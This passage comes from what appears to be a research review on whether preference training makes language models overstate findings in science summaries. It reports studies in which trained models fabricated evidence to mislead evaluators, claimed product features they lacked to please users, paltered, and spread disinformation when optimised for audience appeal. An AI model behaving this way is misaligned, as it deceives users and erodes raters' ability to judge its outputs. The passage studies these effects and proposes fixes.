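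|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. After the model was trained on judgments of arguments, evaluators shown its arguments were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers.

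Raters who compare a summary with a full article face much the same problem as these evaluators, because few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. Some tactics the models learned also resemble spin. They picked out favorable evidence and made arguments with subtle causal errors, though they also fabricated evidence, which is not spin. The main difference is that these models had to defend an answer. A summary has no side to argue for, so a model trained to write one may have fewer ways to learn to mislead raters.

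*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant. The user wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, and could see only the prices. The assistant had private information that showed the cheapest product had the feature, showed it lacked the feature, or left this unclear. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after preference training for immediate user satisfaction.

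| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before | Claimed the feature after |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, the share of responses that acknowledged this fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it represented as true. They conclude that training mostly made the model less likely to report the truth, rather than less accurate in what it represented as true. If the same happened with summaries, a model would overstate a study's findings but still answer direct questions about them correctly, as some models do with spin.

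These effects are very large, but the setting encourages deception more than summarizing does. The assistant was trying to satisfy a customer who couldn't check its claims, while someone who pastes an abstract into a chatbot can check the summary against the text. The experiment is more like the case of a patient who asks about a treatment and never sees the study.

The study also reports that training increased paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Paltering is the category closest to spin, but it is much harder to code than a false claim about 5G. A language model did the coding. When the researchers had people label samples of the same kinds of text, the labelers' agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18). The evidence that training increased paltering is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it increased false claims.

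In the third experiment, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used competition instead of raters. They optimized models to win over simulated audiences, and misleading behavior increased along with success.

| Setting | Gain | Increase in misleading behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
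| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even when the models were explicitly instructed to remain truthful. Disinformation nearly tripled (an increase of 188.6%), but it may still be rare if it was rare to begin with. The setting is more like a press office competing for coverage than a chatbot summarizing an abstract on request. It is relevant to chatbots mainly because developers also compete for users, and could end up selecting models for appeal even if they don't train them on individual ratings.

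### Why the case for summaries is weaker

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that preference training causes overgeneralization. ChatGPT-4.5, a research preview, generalized less often than ChatGPT-4o, but this is weak evidence for their explanation. It would support the explanation only if ChatGPT-4.5 had received less preference training than ChatGPT-4o, or a milder kind. The "research preview" label doesn't establish either, because OpenAI uses preference training for its chatbots and a preview may already have been through it. The two models also differ in many other ways.

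The Claude models also count against the explanation, because they stayed closest to their sources despite preference training. Peters and Chin-Yee found almost the same rate of generalized conclusions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a finished product, as for ChatGPT-4.5, so unfinished tuning cannot explain Claude's rate even if it explains ChatGPT-4.5's moderate one.

Preference training could still be a cause of overstatement, but these results suggest that its effect depends on which answers the developers reward. Hosking and colleagues found that people rated Cohere's Command 52B less assertive than Llama 2 13B Chat at the same level of quality, although both developers had used human preferences in training. Anthropic may have rewarded caution in scientific claims, or Claude may have been more careful before preference training.

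### People say they dislike generics

A 2026 survey suggests that people don't prefer generics, at least when asked directly. They should prefer them if raters' taste for broad claims explains the overgeneralization. Peters and colleagues surveyed 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, and ran the same survey 50 times each on ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. At the end, they asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. The table covers the 345 people who made a choice.

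| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 64% | 48% | 56% |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 16% | 0% | 40% |
| "XYZ might be an effective treatment" | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6% | 52% | 4% |

Many people called the generic "XYZ is" overconfident. ChatGPT-5 often chose it because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. In the main part of the survey, people and models rated 18 real conclusions on five-point scales. ChatGPT-5 rated generics 0.25 points more generalizable and 1.05 points more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 and 0.69 points higher. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them lower than laypeople did on both scales.

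If raters share these views, preference training should make generics rarer. But people comparing two whole chatbot answers may not notice a change from "reduced" to "reduces". People's considered opinion about wording may also differ from their reaction to it. In the same survey, participants overall rated hedged conclusions 0.14 points less credible than generics, although most said they preferred "this study suggests". Peters and colleagues think people's dislike of "might" explains the discrepancy. That can only partly explain it, because two-thirds of the hedged conclusions used "the study suggests" instead. Participants rated past-tense conclusions 0.05 points more credible than generics, so raters who react to credibility would have no reason to mark down the past tense.

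A model's stated choice of wording also doesn't reliably predict how it writes. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the generic wording in only two of 50 runs, but in the earlier study, DeepSeek's chatbot often wrote generalized summaries. The chatbot may have used a different version of the model.

The survey also raises the possibility that models use generics in summaries because they treat the findings as established. Peters and colleagues suggest that developers may train models to trust scientific sources to limit misinformation, which could lead the models to overrate scientific claims. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or a scientific consensus. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior with generics about everyday categories, such as "Ducks lay eggs". Across 12 models, the strongest influence on whether a model accepted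 a generic was whether it judged the statement to be true.

A model that writes "statins reduce heart attacks" when summarizing a single trial may therefore be drawing on other things it has learned about statins. Researchers could check this by having the model summarize abstracts about invented drugs. If it used generic statements just as often for those as for real drugs, background knowledge couldn't be the reason.

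### What readers prefer in research summaries

Two recent studies asked readers to judge model-written summaries of research, and neither found that readers wanted bolder claims. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) ran a blinded trial with 18 systematic reviews. They compared each review's published plain-language summary, written by its authors, with one that ChatGPT-4o wrote from the abstract. Laypeople and members of a Cochrane editorial group considered ChatGPT's summaries good enough to submit in 64% of assessments, compared with 36% for the human ones.

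The summaries that readers preferred were also more open about the weaknesses of the evidence. The two editorial members found that ChatGPT described the limitations well enough in 23 of 36 assessments, compared with 13 of 36 for the human authors.

The comparison wasn't quite fair, however, because the researchers had refined ChatGPT's prompt using Cochrane's guidelines, while the human authors may not have followed them. The two editorial members were also coauthors of the study. Nobody coded the summaries for spin, and a summary can mention limitations and still overstate its main result. The trial may mostly show that a model describes limitations well when instructed to.

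In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with machine learning expertise three abstracts for the same paper: the human-written original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the model wrote from the full paper. Overall, readers chose the edited version 45% of the time and each of the others 27% to 28% of the time. This preference came from readers who knew how each abstract had been written. Readers who didn't know showed no significant preference and couldn't tell the three kinds apart better than chance.

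The comments don't suggest that the readers liked exaggeration either. They often complained that abstracts lacked numbers to support their conclusions. These readers were experts, though, and most had doctorates. To find out whether ordinary raters reward spin, researchers would have to show them two summaries that differ only in how far they go beyond the evidence.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared research summaries written by the same model before and after preference training. Such a comparison would need an open model whose developer has released both versions and the reward model. The earlier version should already follow instructions, because a model trained only to predict text may not produce a usable summary.

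Both versions would summarize the same abstracts with the same prompt, temperature and length limit. Coders who didn't know which version wrote each summary would count causal overstatements, generics and inflated advice separately. The 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used would be a good set to start with.

The researchers would also use the reward model to score pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair containing spin and the other not. They could put the average difference in reward into the formula for the best possible model to predict how much more common spin should become. If spin increased but the reward model didn't favor it, some other part of the training would be responsible.

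The 30 spun and neutral pairs of abstracts from 2014 are too few to test whether a reward model favors spin. If a reward model favors the spun version 60% of the time, researchers need about 194 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the 5% significance level. Yun and colleagues added 150 pairs, which would bring the total to 180, but GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions in the added pairs. Fein and colleagues found that reward models systematically favor or penalize text that resembles the style of particular language models, so a reward model might respond to GPT-4o's style instead of the missing spin. To avoid this, human editors or a single model would have to write both versions in each new pair. The pairs should also be summaries, since the reward model would score summaries during training.

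The strongest version of the experiment would vary which raters supply the preferences. Researchers would train three copies of one starting model on the same summaries, each with choices from a different group: raters who had seen only the summaries, raters who had also read the abstracts, and raters with statistical training. If the copies overstated findings at different rates, the raters' information and skill would be the cause.

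### Rewarding calibrated claims

A calibrated claim is as confident as the evidence justifies. People and models will make such claims only if the reward doesn't favor something else. When Wen and colleagues paid evaluators to judge programs, the bonuses favored overconfidence. Evaluators earned $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence, $4 for one made with 75% confidence and $2 for saying they were unsure. A wrong judgment earned $1 with full confidence and $2 with 75% confidence. An evaluator who was 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 from claiming full confidence, $3.20 from claiming 75% and $2 from saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues chose these bonuses to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

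A standard alternative is to penalize the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judgment is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 60% sure then has an expected penalty of 0.40 for claiming full confidence, 0.25 for claiming 50% and 0.24 for claiming 60%. The expected penalty is lowest when people state their actual confidence, so neither exaggeration nor constant hedging improves their expected score.

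Summaries rarely contain percentages, so Fein and colleagues use a simpler standard for verbal hedges. A reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer lowest. For research summaries, this standard would reward "the drug prevents strokes" if the evidence were a convincing randomized trial and penalize "gardening improves sleep" if it were a survey. A model that hedged every claim would score lower on the trial than one that stated the result directly.

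To bring reward models closer to this standard, Fein and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while reading) for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. They took the average difference between the two as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that direction from the activity before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias in all five reward models, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general test. Afterward, the models tended to favor direct answers to questions they could get right and hedged answers to questions they got wrong.

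Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model with added examples that labeled the vaguer, longer or more flattering answer as worse. This partly fixed the problem. Averaged over the five features, the reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, and the gap between how often it and people chose the version that exaggerated a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Its performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

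Both methods improve a reward model's scores, and a language model trained on better scores should write better answers. These studies didn't test whether its summaries would contain less spin. Science summaries are also harder to score than trivia answers, because a reward model can't score the word "improves" correctly without assessing the study's design. Removing its bias against hedging would stop it from penalizing "was associated with", but it still couldn't identify when the study's design requires that phrase. Developers could begin with registered trials and reward a summary only if a reader could correctly tell from it whether the treatment had worked.
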